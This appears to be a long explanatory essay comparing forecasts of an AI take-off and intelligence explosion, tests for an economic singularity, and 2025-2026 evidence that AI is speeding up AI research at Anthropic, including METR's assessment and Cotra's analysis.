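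The last tasks to be automated increase the pace the most. Automating the first 50 tasks saves 50 days and doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 saves only nine days but multiplies the pace by ten. These limits also assume that AI's working time is negligible. If AI did the 99 tasks ten times as fast as people, the project would take 10.9 days, and the speed-up would be about nine instead of 100.

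Now suppose that automating each further tenth of the tasks takes a year of research at the original pace.

| Share of tasks AI already does | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of research | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Months until AI does another 10% | 12 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

AI takes over the first half of the tasks in four years and the second half in 18 months. Research is already ten times as fast when AI starts on the last tenth, so full automation comes at the end of a long acceleration. The last tasks could be much harder than the rest, but even if the final tenth required ten years of research at the original pace instead of one, it would take only a year at the tenfold pace.

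### Christiano's slow take-off

In a 2018 forecast, Paul Christiano defined the speed of the take-off by the growth of world output. The take-off is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He expected a slow take-off, which would still require growth of about 19 percent a year for four years.

A reply, evidently by Christiano, to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output if AI can fully replace people. Its table assumes that human output stays at 100 and that AI output either triples or quadruples every year.

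| Total output | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output triples | 101 | 104 | 111 | 133 | 200 | 400 |
| AI output quadruples | 100 | 101 | 103 | 113 | 150 | 300 |

In the top row, output almost doubles over four years and then doubles in one year. A little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling, so this take-off counts as slow. In the bottom row, output rises by only half before it doubles in one year, so the take-off is fast. Yet the two economies are similar until year 3, and AI output grows at a constant rate in both.

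The reply raised the probability of a fast take-off from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but put nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. It also gave a reason to expect slower growth. If people and AI need each other's work, they produce more together than the model predicts by simply adding their contributions, so the economy benefits earlier. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

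The definition's main weakness is that it measures output instead of ability. AI could surpass people in the laboratory before businesses made much use of it. The reply concedes that a take-off might count as slow or fast depending on how economists value AI research relative to other work.

Christiano's timing has changed a great deal since 2018. In *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026), he gave maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. A four-year doubling of world output cannot fit into that year, so such a take-off would meet his definition of slow only if the economy took years to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing very little chance of a transition that looks smooth. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano might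 have described much the same world in 2016.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, presented in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts from computing power instead of output. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks in the economy, including those in AI research and chip design. This speeds up work in both fields, and AI's growing usefulness attracts more investment.

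The user has to supply the effective compute needed for full automation and how much less is needed to automate a fifth of the work. Suppose the difference is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, going from a fifth of the work to all of it takes four years. If automation raises growth to 20-fold in the second year and 50-fold in the third, it takes only three.

Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports Davidson's central forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still far too steep. In this model, AI surpasses people as progress accelerates, without a jump in capability.

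The forecast depends heavily on how much compute full automation needs, which nobody knows. A gap ten times as large would take up to a year longer to close at tenfold annual growth. The model measures what AI can do, not what employers use it for. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, lets others test their own assumptions on a website described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

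Davidson's later work, including the 2025 simulation with Houlden, focuses on software-only explosions. His simpler 2026 model predicts that such an explosion would produce superintelligence within about a year.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

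The scenario's pace comes from a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes that AI reaches the level of a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. The paper defines three further milestones. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, and how much AI at each milestone would speed up algorithmic progress.

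| Milestone | Ability | Speed-up from AI | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best researcher's whole job, but faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
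| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The calculation divides the time humans would need by the speed-up, so 19 years of progress takes about nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. Because the speed-up grows during this stage, the simulation gives a median of about four months for it.

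A company with a superhuman coder could use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has researchers. Each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that this makes coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If faster coding were the only gain, a fivefold speed-up would mean that coding had taken about four-fifths of research time. They also count other gains, such as concentrating chips on the best projects instead of sharing them among teams that are still writing code.

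The forecast's three human-only intervals add up to 118 years. By these figures, superhuman AI does not require an explosion, because people working with a fixed stock of chips would develop it in that time, and presumably much sooner with more chips. The feedback loop shortens the 118 years to about one year.

These figures are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the last interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They also gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which would remove the first interval. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. This reliance on intuition is the forecast's main weakness, and the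 detailed simulation doesn't remove it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If this continued, the take-off would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

### The AI Futures Project's later models

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. The new model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

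The new model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to tell which assumptions produce a result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. The paper tentatively suggests that AI could become extremely powerful on this schedule even if it never fully automated coding or acquired superhuman judgement about research. Such a small model depends heavily on the trends continuing, but chips or money could run short before 2032.

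In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this level when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project introduced a simpler way to estimate that date. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated-coder level. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

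If the starting value, the uplift in August, had been only 1.2, the same calculation would give a date about a year later. Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

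The August update also made very fast take-offs less likely by accounting for the time developers need to train each new model, part of what Ord calls generation time. The model still left out AI's help with designing and producing chips. Including it would make very long take-offs less likely.

Three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of at least that large a speedup by November below 4 percent. They now all consider a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar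 work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates with several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

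The first three methods do not model further speed-up from automation. The first, for example, extrapolates the recent pace, so AI would surpass the best human researchers through fast progress that does not accelerate further. However, that pace already includes considerable help from AI, and AI research is only one field. In the forecast, most of the progress from there to broadly superhuman AI comes from the feedback loop.

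The February date is less reliable than the others. The August model assigned a very low probability to the 1.7-fold acceleration, so the simulations that match it use unusual combinations of parameters. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong, and an error in its structure would affect the remaining simulations too.

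Outside forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces an episode in which Kokotajlo discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

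### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the transition to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. The essay offers a framework based on how past technologies spread, not a numerical simulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Factories, for example, got the full benefit of electric motors only after owners redesigned the buildings and production lines, which took decades. Testing and regulation add more delays where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If AI surpassed radiologists in 2027 but hospitals needed ten years to test it, get approval and reorganise their departments,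 patients would see the main effect in 2037, however much AI had improved in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people in most intellectual work, since people can use AI and other tools themselves. They predicted, for example, that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence against the general claim, but only for a field where answers are easy to check.

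Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the wider economy to change gradually, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI itself. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. Slow adoption could still hold back the feedback loop indirectly, by limiting the revenue that pays for chips and the experience AI gains from real work. If these effects are small, broadly superhuman AI could exist in a few data centres while most workplaces look much as they do today.

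### What each model predicts

All of these models except the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor predict that broadly superhuman AI will arrive during a period of rapid or accelerating progress. They differ on how long that period will last and which signs should come first.

| Model | When broadly superhuman AI arrives | Length of the passage | What people should observe beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
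| Christiano (2018) | During an economic acceleration that has already lasted years | At least several years | World output doubles within four years, and AI earns trillions of dollars a year |
| Davidson (2023) | During an explosion | About three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, then up to a year more | AI can do a fifth of all work by value, investment rises, and research on chips and software speeds up |
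| Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) | During an explosion | About a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence | AI does nearly all the coding, and algorithms improve five times as fast while people still choose the experiments |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | During a gradual but very large acceleration | Several years, with over 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 | The automated share of research rises steadily as compute and algorithms improve |
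| Lifland and colleagues (2026) | During an explosion, soon after AI surpasses the best AI researchers | Possibly less than a year | AI's contribution to the pace of progress keeps growing beyond 1.7-fold, and its research judgement overtakes that of the best people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Without an explosion, if at all | Decades | AI scores well on tests long before it changes most workplaces, and productivity rises slowly |

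## Economic growth and the tests for an economic singularity

Broadly superhuman AI could do most of the intellectual work that people are paid for, so many economists expect it to cause explosive growth. Some writers use "explosive growth" to mean output growing about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30 percent a year, while others mean a growth rate that itself rises over time.

### The long record of accelerating growth

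World output probably took thousands of years to double in prehistory, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. A plain exponential can't describe this record.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested one explanation against population estimates going back a million years. The explanation is that more people have more ideas, and an idea can benefit everyone because one person's use of it doesn't prevent others from using it. Better technology produces more food, which supports more people, and the larger population has ideas faster.

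Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On this curve, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. That corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.55, so the curve has a mathematical singularity. Roodman added random shocks such as epidemics, hoping they would make a singularity possible but not inevitable. The model still gave a median date of 2047 and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no singularity would ever occur.

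Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks it could expand enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse, but he doesn't believe that output will become infinite. The data are also weaker than the close fit implies. In his account for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the output figure for 10,000 BCE is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the curve mostly describes population.

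Hanson's model from 2000 fits a similar history without a singularity. It adds together exponential curves for toolmaking, farming and industry. The faster ones started from lower levels, so they took longer to become visible. Growth stays steady for long periods and speeds up when a faster mode overtakes a slower one. As Roodman reports, Hanson extrapolated from the earlier modes and suggested that the next one would double output within days. In an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he put the transition to much faster growth roughly a century and a half away. The few past transitions give little basis for predicting the speed or date of another.

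### The slowdown since the 1960s

The 1960 curve reached an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026, a day apparently chosen as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones. But output has still fallen behind Roodman's curve, on which it would have grown about 6.5 percent in 2019 and would now be growing almost 9 percent a year. Actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

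Roodman found the same problem when he predicted each figure with the model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 percent of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered at random. A single smooth curve therefore misses both the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown.

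Growth probably slowed because parents had fewer children as countries became richer, which broke the link in Kremer's account between higher output and more people. AI could restore a similar link, because a company can use its income to buy chips and run more AI workers. The historical record is therefore better evidence that such a loop can accelerate growth than that a singularity will arrive on any particular date. The strength of the loop would be limited by how well AI can replace people in producing goods and ideas.

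Steady growth isn't a safe assumption either. Roodman points out that standard models produce it only if economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person grew steadily, averaging 1.7 percent a year.

### How automation raises growth and what holds it back

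In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production as a set of tasks. Automation transfers tasks from labour to capital, which includes machines and computers. In the simplest version,

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that machines do. Higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. If technology improves by g percent a year and α stays fixed, output per person eventually grows by g/(1 − α) percent a year. The table assumes that g is 1.

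| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output per person | 1.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |

As α approaches 1, the growth rate rises without limit. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to capital, and the growth rate is roughly proportional to A. If A then rises by 2 percent a year, the growth rate doubles about every 35 years but always stays finite. If machines also do the research that raises A, the model can reach a mathematical singularity.

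This version assumes that people keep spending the same share of their income on each task, however cheap some tasks become. Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider an economy in which tasks are complements. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated tasks, the elasticity of substitution between these and human tasks is 0.5, and machines begin to do 100 times as much. Total output doesn't quite double, and the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. Similarly, when machines made food cheap, agriculture shrank as a share of the economy.

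Growth then depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. In this model, growth can remain steady while machines take over more and more tasks, because each newly automated task soon becomes a smaller part of the economy. This may explain why a century of automation didn't make growth explode. But the model doesn't rule out an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly.

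### Research sectors that feed one another

Aghion, Jones and Jones also reduced Good's intelligence explosion to a single growth equation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces that equation with a network of research sectors, including AI software and computer hardware, in which progress in one sector can speed up research in another. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they can then design better chips, which run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, since higher output pays for more research and computing power.

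Sectors that would slow down on their own can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6 percent and hardware progress by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6 percent and software progress by 0.5 percent. If only one improves, its growth rate falls over time, because 0.6 is less than 1. If both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues derive a general version of this condition, in which the combined feedback loops must outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

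Applying the condition requires labour's share of income, the rate at which research gets harder in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to double the long-run growth rate, and 13 percent would make growth accelerate without limit. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much more slowly than returns in other sectors.

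In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

Several assumptions drive this result:

- AI already does all software research when the six years begin.
- Past estimates of how quickly research gets harder continue to apply.
- Tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck.

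The assumption about bottlenecks matters most for the low thresholds. Suppose AI does 13 percent of tasks and the number of AI workers rises a millionfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, as the model assumes, output rises about sixfold even if nothing else changes, but with an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise by more than 15 percent.

Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI. They cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which extra AI workers become less valuable until the growth they cause trails off. But they argue, much as Tadepalli does for AI research, that growth can keep accelerating if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on how quickly AI can learn the remaining tasks rather than how many it does today. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold could take many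 decades to reach the singularity.

The six-year result therefore illustrates what could happen if the loops are strong and is not a forecast of when the economy will grow that fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed checking economic data for signs of such a transition. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), a working paper that a journal published in 2021, sets the threshold for an economic singularity at growth of 20 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years, but the threshold doesn't require a mathematical singularity.

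In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If it is below 1, better computers eventually make little difference to growth. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates. In one simulation, where the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive a year, growth remains moderate for decades and becomes extreme after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 percent a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

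Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| Variable | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s and growth of only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising | Positive, up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
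| Ratio of capital to output | Rising ever faster | Negative, with a slow fall since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, mainly because of software and other intellectual property |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising | Negative |

The last test is whether official statistics miss some of the gains. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should have an unexplained rise in productivity, but Nordhaus found no broad rise.

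He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending to products whose prices were falling fast, which would raise average growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, the share spent on these products fell slightly, which reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 if the recent trend continued. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share. These dates are much weaker evidence than the test results, because he projected past trends forward at a steady pace, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they will accelerate.

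Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* later updated Nordhaus's tests. It kept the tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital. It dropped the elasticity test because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and the test for unrecorded productivity because no regular data exist. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because automated production might yield more output per machine and so lower the ratio. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

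The lab added new indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. On 1 July 2026, six were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) were all neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

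The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both had been rising for years before modern AI. The lab compares recent values with simulations centred on the trend's 2010 level, so an indicator that simply keeps rising can eventually count as strong evidence. Neither result shows that AI caused a break in the trend.

### Output can lag behind ability or run ahead of it

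AI could become broadly superhuman before any of the growth indicators changed. Cunningham and colleagues note that rising revenue at a single AI company can pay for more chips even if AI has little effect on national output.

Low adoption also limits AI's effect on output. According to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, workers in the United States used generative AI for 5.7 percent of their working hours by mid-2025. Even if it had made those hours 50 percent more productive, total output would have been less than 3 percent higher.

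*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives further reasons for a delay. Faster work on one task needn't raise a whole company's output by as much. With earlier general-purpose technologies, measured productivity rose years after the investment. Statisticians can also miss gains when prices fall quickly, or credit the gains to other industries that use AI.

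Interest rates and investment might respond sooner because they reflect expectations. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher returns. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as mild evidence, up from neutral in an earlier version of the tracker, but government borrowing can also raise these rates. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate from technology companies' investment plans that an AI boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be a large gain for one sector, but far less than an economic singularity.

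The opposite error is also possible, because growth can rise without superhuman AI, as it did in the industrial revolution. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, AI only has to match workers at 13 percent of tasks for growth to accelerate. Building data centres also adds to output before they run any AI. Soto and colleagues found that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of equipment offset much of it in some quarters.

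Economists disagree about the recent US productivity data. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that US productivity took off after its growth doubled in 2025. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against this optimistic reading. It notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, began to assume gains from AI in February 2026. Five months later, the Stanford tracker still found no break in labour productivity growth.

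A longer run of data would help settle that dispute, but it might come too late to give warning of a fast take-off. The tracker uses one-year averages to smooth out short-term swings. If AI went from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, as some forecasters consider possible, the take-off could be nearly over before the averages changed much.

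## Measured signs of acceleration in 2025 and 2026

Tests of AI models and records from inside AI companies can show an acceleration long before national productivity does. The most detailed evidence of this kind concerns Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This could be the start of an explosion or a one-time increase to a faster, steady rate.

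### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

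The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate depends on how the comparison is set up, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks only, and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

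Unreleased models make a large difference to the evidence for acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could support the view that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at its old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview with unusually large amounts of compute, in which case later models could improve more slowly. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out a one-time jump.

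METR's tentative guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use in their forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

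Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and finds that AI's share falls below half. For example, if labour and research compute both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. METR's finding about compute concerns training runs, so it doesn't show how much the experiments contributed. This matters because an acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining.

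*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

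METR is more independent than Anthropic but depends on AI companies for access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is a mild reason to trust its summary, but the summary is still a judgement by a few people about data that almost nobody else has seen.

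### Anthropic's own estimates

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

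The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy, in force since July, sets a threshold that the company crosses when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time Anthropic filed to go public, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

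### Cotra's inference about research labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in four steps that a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

| Step | Speed-up | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress is twice as fast | 2 | METR's central estimate is correct, and AI caused most of the change |
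| Software has to supply all the extra progress | 2 to 3 | Training compute still grows at its old rate |
| Labour has to supply all the extra software progress | 4 to 9 | Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that compute still grows at its old rate |
| Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner | About 10 | AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace |

The second step assumes that software and training compute each used to supply half of all progress. If total progress has doubled while compute's contribution has stayed the same, software must contribute three times as much as before. The third step uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). If compute for experiments stays on trend, labour must rise ninefold to triple the rate of software progress.

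Cotra's tenfold gain means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside the company. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the first number. The next table repeats the second and third steps for several values of that number within METR's range, with software and training compute again each accounting for half of progress.

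| Overall progress | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Research labour | 2.6 | 3.2 | 9 | 25 |

The assumption about compute for experiments matters just as much. If that compute had risen above its trend by the same factor as labour, a threefold gain in software progress would need only a threefold gain in labour. Tadepalli's objection, if correct, would therefore weaken Cotra's estimate even more than METR's. If labour and compute were instead strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could have more than doubled software progress while compute stayed on trend. A true threefold gain would mean that compute is a weaker bottleneck than this, or that researchers had more of it than the trend implies.

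Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to her estimate but only weak confirmation of it. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects. An analysis for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had found even a fourfold gain in labour very unlikely. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. The earlier calibration, in which the feedback loop reached 9 percent per index point against a threshold of 15, predates METR's assessment and assumed a fourfold gain. If Cotra's figure is roughly right, that calibration may understate the loop's present strength.

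### Time horizons and messier work

METR measures the time horizons of publicly available models, the best of which had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

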